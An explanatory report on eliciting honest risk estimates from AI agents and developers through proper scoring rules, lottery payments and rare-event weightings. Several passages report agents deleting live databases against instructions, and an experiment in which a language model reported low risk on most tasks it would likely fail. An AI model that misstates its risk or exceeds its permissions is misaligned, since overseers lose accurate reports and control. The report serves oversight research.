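# Eliciting honest risk estimates from AI agents and their operators

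## What is an honest risk estimate, and why is it hard to get one?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that takes actions such as editing code, sending payments or running commands on a server. Before an action goes ahead, an overseer, who can be a user, a safety team, an insurer or a regulator, may want to know how likely it is to do damage. The best-informed source is often the agent or its operator, the company or person that develops or runs the agent and answers for its risk. Either may gain by understating the risk. Since the mid-twentieth century, statisticians and economists have designed payments under which a forecaster does best by stating the probability they actually believe. Whether such payments can work on AI agents and their operators is a newer question.

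A risk report is a stated probability that a given action or period of operation causes a defined harm. It is honest when it equals the probability the reporter actually believes.

### A database change and a catastrophe

Suppose a coding agent is about to run a migration, a script that changes the structure of a live database, and its user asks how likely this is to destroy customer data. Agents have done so before. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database against its instructions. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Three months later, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test copy and destroyed it, and backups restored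 only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026).

In the other case, a regulator asks a developer for the yearly chance that its model contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of this kind of risk, with ratings in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for February rated the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible". In April Anthropic called the risk from misalignment, roughly a model's pursuit of goals its makers did not intend, "very low, but higher than" before. By August the rating was "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The supporting claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August range from "somewhat likely" to "very unlikely".

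No record of events could show such ratings to be right or wrong, because "low" could mean one chance in fifty or one in fifty thousand, and two readers can interpret it differently. So the developer in this second case has to give a number.

### Honest, accurate, calibrated

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one believes. It counts an answer as honest if it names the outcome the agent finds most probable. That definition works for questions with one best answer but is too coarse for risk. Under that definition, an agent that puts the chance of data loss at 30% could honestly answer "no, it will not destroy data". This report therefore uses a stricter standard, which requires the agent to report the 30%.

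An honest risk estimate can be wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging, and the February risk assessment left these platforms out. Anthropic has since changed its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". The first rating looks sincere, because nothing in the article suggests that the company knew about the gap in February. Staff who read the most suspicious transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, so the change reflects new information about the gap rather than any known harm.

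A dishonest report can also be accurate. If an agent believes a migration has a 30% chance of destroying data but reports 2% to get it approved, the report is dishonest. It would still be accurate, by luck, if migrations of this kind destroy data 2% of the time.

One outcome settles neither question, because a harm with a 2% chance sometimes happens and a harm with a 30% chance usually doesn't. Over many reports an overseer can check two things. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of the changes that get a report of 20%, about a fifth should go wrong. Discrimination is the ability to give higher figures to the cases that do go wrong. A common measure is AUROC: draw one harmful and one harmless case at random, and ask how often the harmful one had the higher report, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.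 (Studies of agents, including that of Rabanser and colleagues, mostly record confidence in success. The figures here and later give the complement, the chance of failure or harm.)

Imagine three agents that each report on the same ten migrations, two of which destroy data.

| Agent | Reports on the eight harmless changes | Reports on the two harmful ones | Average report | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
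| A | 20% each | 20% each | 20% | 0.5 |
| B | 5% each | 10% each | 6% | 1 |
| C | 0% for six, 50% for two | 50% each | 20% | 0.875 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated and useless for choosing which change to stop. Agent B sorts perfectly, but a user who takes its numbers at face value, and blocks only what exceeds 10%, lets both disasters through. Agent C is calibrated and also narrows the search to four changes. (Ten cases are far too few to tell its 0% from 3%.)

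The table does not show whether either agent was honest. Agent A may have had strong evidence about which two migrations were dangerous and hidden it by reporting the average risk, which would leave its calibration perfect. Agent B may have believed the low figures it reported. Good statistics are therefore weak evidence of honesty, and an overseer who wants all of an agent's information has to give the agent a reason to share it.

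### What the agent and the operator know

The coding agent has read the script, the database's structure and the error messages, and the record of its work shows which tests it skipped. The user may have seen only a two-line summary. Even with equal access, the agent may infer more from the material. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams its laser-ranging data to a human. The human receives every point but cannot interpret them, while the drone's system can infer the shapes of nearby objects.

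Developers cannot directly reward an agent for honesty during training, because they have no dependable way to read its beliefs from its internals and so cannot check whether its report matches them. They can base the reward only on what they observe, such as the report and, sometimes, the outcome.

An operator has test results, incident records and the opinions of its staff, while outsiders see only what it releases. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists this asymmetry as one reason AI risk is so uncertain. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the misalignment part of Anthropic's August assessment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the reviewers worked solely from the company's own report and that the company could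 veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. Anthropic gave more access to a copy of its model Mythos 5, which could read internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft assessment. According to The Next Web, the model's review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that the company had redacted an important incident in full. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair.

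Even a company's private evidence about a risk can be limited. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February rating for that risk rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the models had become too capable for most of the relevant tests to measure. A company may also have no single probability to report. The Next Web reports that senior people at Anthropic disagreed about the August rating, and the company wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" but that it chose "low" to reflect uncertainty.

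### What counts as payment

An agent has no money to gain or lose, but its reports can have consequences that shape later reports. The most direct is training reward, the number a training algorithm uses to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. A second is selection, which requires no further training. If an operator has an agent draft eight plans, each with a risk estimate, and runs the one with the lowest estimate, the operator will tend to pick a plan whose risk the agent understated. A third is later permissions, because a user who trusts the agent gives it more to do.

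Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model this last kind in *The Confidence Game*. A user either does a task herself, at some cost but with certain success, or pays a smaller fee to an agent that may fail. The agent collects the fee even if it fails, and the user does not know whether it is honest or strategic. In the two-round version that they solve, honest reporting by a strategic agent is not an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure after a low-risk report to bad luck, so an agent facing a hard task could report low risk without hurting its reputation.

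They then put a language model in the agent's place and gave it the true odds for each task, so ignorance could not explain a false report. The model still reported low risk on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

Users can only partly correct for the distortion by discounting the agent's reports. Under the measured behaviour, a trusting user lost 68% of what she stood to gain by delegating to an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% could not be recovered even by a user who knew exactly how the agent distorted its reports, because no correction can separate easy tasks from hard ones once both get the same low figure.

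An agent can also gain by overstating risk. An agent likely to fail at a task can protect its record by getting the task refused, and one whose training penalises visible errors more than idleness has a similar reason to overstate. This was rare in the experiment, where the model reported high risk on under 2% of the tasks it would probably complete. But the incentive there was a fee for work, and a heavy penalty for failure might well produce a different pattern.

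An operator's incentives are easier to recognise, and include revenue, fees, liability and licences. Touzet and colleagues sketch a system in which developers estimate their own risks, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with a fixed threshold before deployment. Under such a system, a developer would have a reason to report a figure just under the threshold, because it could then deploy the model and earn revenue from it. An insurance premium or a fee that rises with the reported risk also rewards a low estimate, as does pressure to release models quickly. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. In its prospectus, the company stressed continuous model releases as the way to stay competitive, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic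 warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

In that same prospectus, the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", about six weeks after rating its misalignment risk "low". The two statements are compatible, since a catastrophe can be possible but unlikely. But the incentives behind them differ. Warning investors makes a company harder to sue for hiding a danger, whereas it may lose permission to operate if it tells a regulator that its risk is high. Within a company, an employee also takes more blame for approving a launch that goes wrong than for delaying one that would have gone well.

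### Fixing the event

Before any of these payments can be tied to a probability, both sides must agree on which event it describes. "Destroys customer data" could include or exclude a loss that backups restore within an hour, and an agent could honestly give 5% for any loss and 0.5% for permanent loss. Task failure is a different event from either. A migration that crashes and undoes itself fails without doing harm, and one that deletes every phone number still counts as a success if the test is whether it ran to completion. Rabanser and colleagues measure the severity of harm separately for this reason.

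The time window matters as much. Corrupted records may go unnoticed until someone opens an old invoice. For the developer, a constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 9.6% over ten years, so two people who agree about the risk can quote figures almost ten times apart if one means a year and the other a decade. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. His figure isn't directly comparable with his employer's "low" rating, because it covers one particular outcome over ten years from any company's AI, while the rating covers harm from the company's own models.

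The estimate also has to define "contributes to". In its February assessment, Anthropic distinguished between the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers and the risk there would be if the whole industry had models and practices like its own. The added risk can be tiny while the industry-wide risk is large. The company also used "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and left the thresholds in California's AI transparency law to separate documents. A version that could be scored might read, "Between 1 January and 31 December, a single incident kills more than a hundred people, and an independent panel finds that it would not have happened without the model's help."

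The panel is needed because somebody has to judge, but a reporter who is paid according to the judge's verdict has reason to forecast that verdict. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns to assess code from a human engineer's labels. It may learn which code is correct or which code the engineer would call correct, and these differ when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the coding agent's payment depends on whether the user complains within a week, it earns the most by reporting the chance of a complaint, which leaves out any damage that nobody notices.

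### Four difficulties

Even a well-defined event may be too rare to hold anyone to an honest estimate. Suppose the agent believes the probability of data loss is one in a thousand per migration but reports one in ten thousand. The chance of completing a thousand migrations without a loss is 90% if the reported figure is right and 37% if the agent's real estimate is right, so a clean record does little to expose the understatement. The developer's yearly report can be checked against only one outcome a year.

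Outcomes can also come late or not at all. Sabotaged safety research might cause harm years after the report, when the people who wrote it have left and the payment has been settled. Investigators may never establish what part the model played.

People often decide whether to run a migration or ship a model based on a risk report, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. The reporter therefore weighs any payment for accuracy against the value of getting approval. If approval is refused, the migration or release doesn't happen, so nobody can check the estimate against the outcome.

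Finally, reporters can influence outcomes and each other. An agent that predicts trouble can cause it by working carelessly, and an operator can decide how hard to look for incidents. When there is no outcome to check a report against, an overseer might compare reports from several agents, but ten copies of one model can all give the same low estimate even if none of them has examined the database.

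## How does a scoring rule reward honesty?

To set those four difficulties aside for now, suppose that the database migration will run whatever the agent reports, that data loss is fairly common, and that anyone can see by the next morning whether data was lost. The agent believes the chance of data loss is 20%. Before asking for the agent's report, the overseer announces a scoring rule, which is a payment that depends only on the reported probability and the outcome.

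### A payment that fails

An obvious scheme is to pay the agent the probability it gave to whatever happened. If it reports 20%, it gets 0.20 when the migration destroys data and 0.80 when it doesn't. But consider what the agent expects to earn from a report r:

0.2 × r + 0.8 × (1 − r) = 0.8 − 0.6r

If an agent's score is the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurred, honesty is not its best strategy. An agent that believes a risk is 20% expects a score of 0.68 if it reports 20% and 0.80 if it reports 0%, so it does best to deny the risk altogether. For an agent that believes the risk is p, the slope of the expected score with respect to the report is 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half and positive when it is above. An agent that believes 1% and an agent that believes 49% will therefore both report zero, and one that believes 51% will report certainty. Neyman (2024),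 in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a weather forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. She expects a score of 0.54 if she reports those probabilities and 0.70 if she announces certain sunshine.

A penalty equal to the absolute difference between the agent's report and the outcome (0 or 1) fails in the same way, because that difference is one minus the probability the agent gave to what happened.

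### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. A rule that is proper but not strictly proper can leave the agent with no reason to prefer the honest report. A flat fee is one example, because every report earns the same amount. Another is a rule that pays a dollar if the outcome the agent reports as more likely occurs. Under that rule, an agent that believes an event has a 1% chance can report 49% and expect the same payment.

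Squaring the distance makes the rule strict. Let the outcome x be 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it doesn't, and charge the agent (r − x)², the Brier score. An agent that believes p pays (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p, so it expects to pay

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

Multiplying out gives p − 2pr + pr² + r² − pr². The two pr² terms cancel, which leaves

r² − 2pr + p

Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

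(r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term is the agent's uncertainty, and no report can change it. The first term is zero when r equals p and positive everywhere else, so the honest report has the lowest expected penalty. The square works because each further step away from the honest report adds more to the expected penalty than the last. Under the failed payment, every step toward one end of the scale gained the agent the same amount, so it moved its report all the way to that end.

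The log score is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened, which is ln r if the harm happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. The agent's expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). The slope of this with respect to r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below p, zero at p and negative above it, so the expected score is highest when the agent reports p. The Brier and log scores differ most at the extremes. If an agent reports 0% and the harm happens, it gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and a log score of minus infinity. An overseer can't collect an infinite fine, so one who uses the log score in practice has to rule out reports of exactly 0% and 100%.

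(Some authors, including Neyman, add up the squared errors for "harm" and "no harm", which doubles every Brier figure and changes no incentive.)

The overseer can multiply a score by any positive constant and add any constant without changing the incentive to be honest. For example, paying $100 × (1 − Brier score) keeps every payment between $0 and $100. Converting scores to "skill scores", which forecasters often publish, is riskier. A skill score divides the improvement over some baseline forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from gaming the skill score fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

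### One curve behind every proper rule

Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest reporter who believes an event has probability p. For the Brier score, with the penalty counted as negative, G(p) = −p(1 − p). This curve is bowl-shaped, falling from 0 at p = 0 to −0.25 at p = 1/2 and rising back to 0 at p = 1. For the log score, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is a deeper bowl. Both curves are strictly convex, meaning they bend upwards everywhere.

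Every strictly proper rule has such a curve, and every such curve yields a strictly proper rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with a general version of this result in 1956. Leonard Savage developed it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave it a rigorous and more general form. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, the recipe is:

- payment if the harm happens: G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)
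- payment if it doesn't: G(r) − rG′(r)

Here G′(r) is the slope of the curve at the reported probability r. The tangent line at r gives both payments. Its height at probability 1 is the payment if the harm happens, and its height at probability 0 is the payment if it doesn't.

An agent that believes an event has probability p expects a score of p times the ruler's right-hand height plus 1 − p times its left-hand height, which equals the ruler's height above the point p. A curve that bends upwards lies above the ruler except where they touch, so the agent's expected score reaches the curve only if it reports p. Conversely, every proper rule produces a curve that bends upwards. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in the agent's belief. Under a proper rule, an honest report always gives the highest of these lines, so the honest agent's expected score follows their upper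 edge, which can only bend upwards.

An overseer can choose the curve to suit the decisions at stake. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Schervish that shows how. Suppose an overseer would block every migration with a reported risk above some cutoff c. The agent's penalty is c if its report would have blocked a harmless migration, and 1 − c if it would have let a harmful one through. Adding up these penalties over all possible cutoffs, with equal weights, gives the Brier score. Weighting each cutoff by 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the log score instead. A cutoff of 1% then counts about 25 times as much as a cutoff of 50%, which makes the log score a natural candidate for very small probabilities.

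### What a false report costs

The gap between the curve and the ruler, measured above the agent's true belief, is the misreporting cost:

G(p) − G(r) − (p − r)G′(r)

Mathematicians call this a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score it comes to (p − r)², the term in the derivation above. For the log score it is p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)), which statisticians know as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The coding agent, with its belief of 20%, faces these figures:

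| Report | Brier penalty if harm | Brier penalty if no harm | Expected Brier penalty | Misreporting cost (Brier) | Expected log score | Misreporting cost (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1825 | 0.0225 | −0.640 | 0.140 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 | −0.693 | 0.193 |

If the true probability of an event is 20%, reporting 50% adds four times as much to the expected Brier penalty as reporting 5%, because 50% is twice as far from 20% and the Brier score squares the distance. Under the log score, reporting 50% adds only 1.4 times as much, because that score more heavily penalizes reports that come close to ruling out something that then happens.

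If the payment is $100 × (1 − Brier score), an honest report of 20% earns $84 on average and a report of 5% earns $81.75. That $2.25 difference is the agent's only incentive to be honest. In most individual cases, however, the lower report pays more. Four times out of five the migration does no harm, and the agent that reported 5% collects $99.75, while an honest one would have collected $96. One time in five the migration does harm, and the agent collects $9.75 instead of $36. Someone comparing the two policies by results alone would need about a hundred migrations to clearly distinguish the advantage of honesty from luck.

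### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the reporter cares only about the expected score, not about how much the score varies or whether it beats a rival's. It also assumes that the outcome becomes known, under a definition both sides accepted beforehand, and that the report has no other effects. If a low figure also gets the migration approved, and approval is worth more than $2.25 to the agent, the agent will give the low figure.

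The proof also takes the agent's belief as given, so it doesn't show that the agent will examine the database before answering. Suppose the agent guesses 20% from the user's two-line summary, and reading the script would move its estimate to 50% one time in three and to 5% otherwise. Under the Brier payment, reading the script raises the expected payment by $4.50. If avoiding the effort is worth more than $4.50 to the agent, it does best to skip the script and honestly report 20%.

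*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) looks for the proper rule that gives an agent the strongest incentive to investigate before reporting, while keeping payments within fixed limits. In this example, that rule pays $100 if the agent reports 20% or more and the harm happens, $25 if it reports less and the harm doesn't happen, and nothing otherwise. Reading the script is now worth $12.50 to the agent. But the agent only has to reveal which side of 20% its estimate falls on. The overseer can get an exact figure by mixing in a small share of a strictly proper rule, though the reward for exactness shrinks in proportion to that share.

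### Reporters who dislike risk

In the example, an honest report is a gamble that pays either $96 or $36, while a report of 50% always pays $75. A reporter who cares only about the average payment will report honestly, but a sufficiently cautious one will report 50% to guarantee the $75.

Most people who are cautious would report a number somewhere in between. Suppose a person would swap an even chance of $100 for a sure $38, and their caution doesn't vary with wealth. If this person believes the probability is 20%, they do best to report about 28%. In *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) proved that under any of the usual rules that treat the two outcomes alike, risk-averse people shift their reports towards 50% without reaching it, and shift them further the more they dislike risk.

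Under their formula for the log score, the same cautious person reports 33% if the overseer pays $100 times the score, and about 22% if the overseer pays $10 times the score. Smaller stakes therefore reduce the distortion, but they also reduce the money a person expects to lose by misreporting, so the payment does less to outweigh any other reason to lie. Rescaling the payment may not help at all for people whose caution depends on the share of their wealth at stake.

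Since most harms an overseer asks about are less likely than not, this caution leads reporters to overstate risks. One reporter's figures would still rank the risks correctly, but they would be less well calibrated. Comparing figures from different reporters can get even the ranking wrong, because one company's 30% may reflect real danger while another's reflects only caution. It is less clear how far this applies to AI agents. Training that raises average reward gives an agent no obvious reason to avoid variation in its reward, whereas the people who write an operator's risk reports may worry about losing their jobs.

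### Paying in lottery tickets

Economists address risk aversion by paying reporters in chances of winning a fixed prize. Suppose a reporter believes the risk of harm is 20%. Reporting 20% earns a 96% chance of the prize if the harm doesn't happen and a 36% chance if it does, or 84% overall. Reporting 50% earns a 75% chance overall. Since the reporter ends up either with the prize or without it, a cautious reporter can't settle for a smaller but safer sum. Anyone who wants the prize should want the largest overall chance of it, however cautious they are. Hossain and Okui published this scheme in 2013 as the binarized scoring rule.

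The overseer can apply the scoring rule without showing anyone a formula, by drawing two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the harm happens, the reporter wins when the report is above the smaller number. If the harm doesn't happen, the reporter wins when the report is below the larger number.

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, November 2026) shows that ordinary money can do the same job for reporters whose caution doesn't vary with wealth, provided the overseer knows how cautious they are. The method applies the ruler construction to the reporter's utility from each payment instead of to the dollars. For the cautious person above, the payments for a report of 20% would fall from $96 and $36 to about $93 and $26, and the sure payment for a report of 50% would fall from $75 to about $64. The sure payment is then worth less to this person than the gamble,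 so 20% is again the best report.

If the overseer doesn't know how risk-averse the reporter is, the payment has to be proper at every level of risk aversion. Liu and Saona prove that only two kinds of fixed payment are. One doesn't depend on the report, except that it may treat reports of exactly 0% or 100% differently. The other pays a higher sum if the outcome reported as likelier happens and a lower sum if it doesn't. That can reveal whether a harm is more likely than not, but it can't separate a 20% risk from a 0.1% risk, a difference the overseer needs to know about. Getting an exact probability therefore requires some randomness in the payment, as in the lottery.

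### When people understand the incentives

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested the lottery scheme on undergraduates in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn, and participants reported the probability that it was red for a chance to win $8. The screen showed the true probability, for example two in ten, so the researchers knew the honest answer and counted any other as false. They told everyone that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning, but varied how much each group of about 60 people learned about the payoffs.

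| What participants saw | False reports | False reports when the true probability was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No payoff numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A verbal description of the two random draws | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Chances of winning for each possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

People who could see exactly how the scheme rewarded honesty were about twice as likely to report falsely as people who could not. Most of the extra false reports moved towards 50%. Another group began without the payoff numbers and learned them from feedback after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

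Risk aversion doesn't explain this, since the lottery should remove its effect and the participants' measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. Some of the misreporting came from difficulty with the arithmetic. With the calculator, false reports no longer leaned towards the middle, though the overall drop in false reports was too small to rule out chance. Another cause seems to be that the payoffs make hedging look attractive. Someone who moves from an honest 20% to 30% raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is red, and lowers it from 96% to 91% if the urn is blue. The overall chance falls only from 84% to 83%. One participant explained that staying near 50–50 meant a 75% chance of the prize every time.

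To check that the payoffs themselves were the problem, Danz and colleagues had 162 people choose from the same pairs of chances without asking about their beliefs, and most failed to pick the best pair. The Brier score paid in money did little better. For probabilities other than 50%, 39.2% of reports were false when people were shown the payoff numbers and 25.6% when they were not.

Such errors can hide real differences between reporters. In a replication of a well-known study of competition, men rated their chance of winning a tournament 15 percentage points higher than similarly performing women did when participants saw no payoff numbers. With the numbers on screen, the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 4 points. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular ways of paying people to report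 their beliefs discourage truthful answers.

The students had little reason to work the problem out, because reporting 30% instead of 20% cost them about eight cents. A company with millions at stake could hire someone to find the best report, and we can't predict from the experiments what it would do. They do show that proving a rule strictly proper doesn't guarantee honest answers, even from people with no reason to prefer one answer to another.

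Withholding the payoff numbers worked best in the laboratory, but Danz and colleagues are uneasy about incentives that work only when people can't see them. They suggest asking a coarser question, such as whether the probability is above 30%, with a starker difference between the payoffs. An overseer who cares only about whether a risk exceeds some limit would lose little by asking just that, though the answer would then also be a request for permission.

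## Does the reward still work when harm is very rare?

A 20% risk of data loss made the arithmetic easy, but few people would let an agent work on a live database with that much risk. In the earlier, more realistic case, an agent believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 but considers reporting 1 in 10,000. The proof that honesty earns the best expected score holds for probabilities of any size, so 1 in 1,000 is still the agent's best report. But reporting 1 in 10,000 would lower its expected score very little.

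### A reward that fades

Here misreporting worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0009², or about 0.0000008, and the expected log score by about 0.0014. If the overseer pays $100 × (1 − Brier score), understating the risk tenfold costs the agent less than a hundredth of a cent on average, so almost any benefit from getting the migration approved would outweigh it. To restore the $2.25 incentive of the 20% example, the overseer would have to raise the $100 to about $2.8 million per migration.

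The same tenfold understatement looks like this at three levels of risk:

| Believed risk | Reported risk | Brier misreporting cost | Log misreporting cost | Harm-free actions that favour the lower figure 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.0081 | 0.14 | 31 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 | 3,300 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 0.00000000000081 | 0.0000014 | 3.3 million |

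Each time the risk falls by a factor of ten, the expected penalty for misreporting it by a given factor falls about a hundredfold under the Brier score and about tenfold under the log score. Both rules also penalize exaggeration more than understatement, the opposite of what an overseer who mainly fears understatement would want. An agent that believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 and reports 1 in 100 expects to lose 0.000081 under the Brier score and 0.0067 under the log score. Those losses are, respectively, a hundred times and about five times what it would expect to lose by reporting 1 in 10,000.

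Every proper rule has this problem to some degree. When no harm occurs, a lower risk report always pays at least as much as a higher one, so an honest agent can earn more than one that understates the risk only when the harm occurs. If the risk is one in a million, for the honest agent to earn $2.25 more on average, the understating agent must lose at least $2.25 million more than the honest one when the harm occurs.

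### How long a clean record takes

The last column of the table shows how slowly clean migrations distinguish the two risks. The probability that a migration goes well is 0.9999 if the risk is 1 in 10,000 and 0.999 if it is 1 in 1,000, so each clean migration favours the lower figure by a factor of about 1.0009. These factors multiply, so reaching 20 to 1 takes ln 20 / 0.0009, or about 3,300, clean migrations. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, the agent would have only a 3.6% chance of getting that far without a loss.

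If the risk is one in a million per migration, a company that ran a thousand migrations a day would need nine years. A developer reporting a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 would need 3,300 years. Both calculations assume a constant risk, but companies often replace their models within months.

A single loss favours the higher figure by ten to one, enough to cancel the evidence from some 2,600 clean migrations. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, the evidence against the lower report reaches 20 to 1 after about 2,100 migrations on average. This is ln 20 divided by 0.0014, the average log score lost per migration by misreporting. The difference between two reporters' total log scores is the logarithm of the odds by which the record favours one over the other, so the incentive to report honestly and the evidence against misreporting shrink together as harm becomes rarer.

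### When the reporter can lose only so much

The log score's incentive for honesty weakens more slowly as harm becomes rarer, because its penalty has no upper limit. In practice, though, the penalty has to be capped, since reporters have limited money and training algorithms need finite rewards.

Suppose the overseer charges the agent's operator $1,000 per point of log score, and the operator can pay at most $10,000. The operator believes the risk of harm is 1 in 10,000. An honest report costs about $0.10 if no harm occurs and $9,210 if it does, while a report of zero costs nothing if no harm occurs and $10,000 if it does. Reporting honestly therefore saves $790 in one case out of 10,000, worth about eight cents on average, but costs ten cents the rest of the time, so the operator does better to report zero.

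If a reporter can lose at most L points, reporting zero is their best choice whenever they believe the probability of harm is below about e^(1−L). With a limit of ten points, that threshold is about 1 in 8,100. The overseer could lower the price to $600 per point, so that the same $10,000 would cover nearly 17 points and a reporter who believed the risk was one in a million would again do best by reporting it honestly. But understating that risk tenfold would then cost the reporter less than a tenth of a cent on average.

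A training setup can contain a limit of this kind for purely technical reasons. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict news events, using five proper scoring rules as rewards. To keep the computation stable, they treated any forecast below 0.001 as 0.001, which stops the log score at about −6.9. Reports of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and zero therefore all earn the same reward. This hardly matters for their questions, more than a quarter of which resolved "yes", but a reward copied from that setup couldn't teach a model to distinguish between risks of 1 in 1,000 or less.

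Training would also include very few harms. The 200 training steps used 32 questions each, so if every question had concerned a 1 in 1,000 risk, about six harms would have occurred in the whole run. At 1 in a million, there would almost certainly have been none, and the lowest forecast would have earned the best reward every time.

### Putting more weight near zero

A proper scoring rule amounts to a choice of weights on the possible cutoffs for blocking an action, so the overseer can shift weight towards small cutoffs. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) describes rules this way. Its beta family gives a cutoff c the weight c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1). Setting α and β to 1 produces the Brier score, and setting both to 0 produces the log score. A negative α puts even more weight near zero.

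How heavily to weight estimates near zero depends on how the incentive should shrink as the risk falls. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show that if the weight near zero is 1/c^a, the penalty for a fixed relative error is proportional to the risk raised to the power 2 − a. The Brier score has a = 0 and the log score has a = 1, which gives the pattern in the table. With a = 2, the penalty doesn't shrink as the risk falls. A tenfold understatement loses 6.7 points whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or one in a million, and a tenfold exaggeration loses 1.4, so this rule also encourages caution. According to Parulekar and Liu, understating and exaggerating by the same factor are penalised equally at a = 1.5.

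The payments that achieve this are lopsided. For a report r, one version pays 1 + ln(1/r) points if nothing happens and 1/r points less if the harm occurs. An honest agent that believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 receives 7.9 points almost every time and loses 992 when data is destroyed. One that believes it is one in a million receives 14.8 points and can lose almost a million. If the overseer scales the points so that understating the risk tenfold costs the agent $2.25 on average, the standard deviation of the honest agent's payment is about $11 per action at 1 in 1,000 and $336 at one in a million, roughly thirty times as much for the same incentive.

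A large penalty also brings back the problem of limited funds. Parulekar and Liu keep the penalty finite, even for a report of zero, by adding a small constant to c in the weight. At values far below that constant, the weight is nearly flat, so the rule behaves like a scaled-up Brier score, and its incentive shrinks with the square of the risk.

(A rule that emphasises "low" probabilities may not emphasise rare ones. One of the rewards that Turtel and colleagues tested, with α = 2 and β = 8, gives most weight to cutoffs around one in eight and none at zero. For the 1 in 1,000 example its incentive is about 35 times weaker than the Brier score's, if both rules have the same total weight. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use α = 2 and β = 4 on agents' chances of success. Restated for harm, that weight falls with the cube of the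 cutoff.)

Extra weight also doesn't add evidence. If one reporter always gives 1 in 1,000 and another always gives 1 in 10,000, any proper score ranks them by how many harms occur. Over 3,300 migrations, the Brier and log scores favour the higher figure if at least two destroy data, and the rule with a = 2 favours it after just one. The choice of rule only changes how many harms it takes to favour the higher figure.

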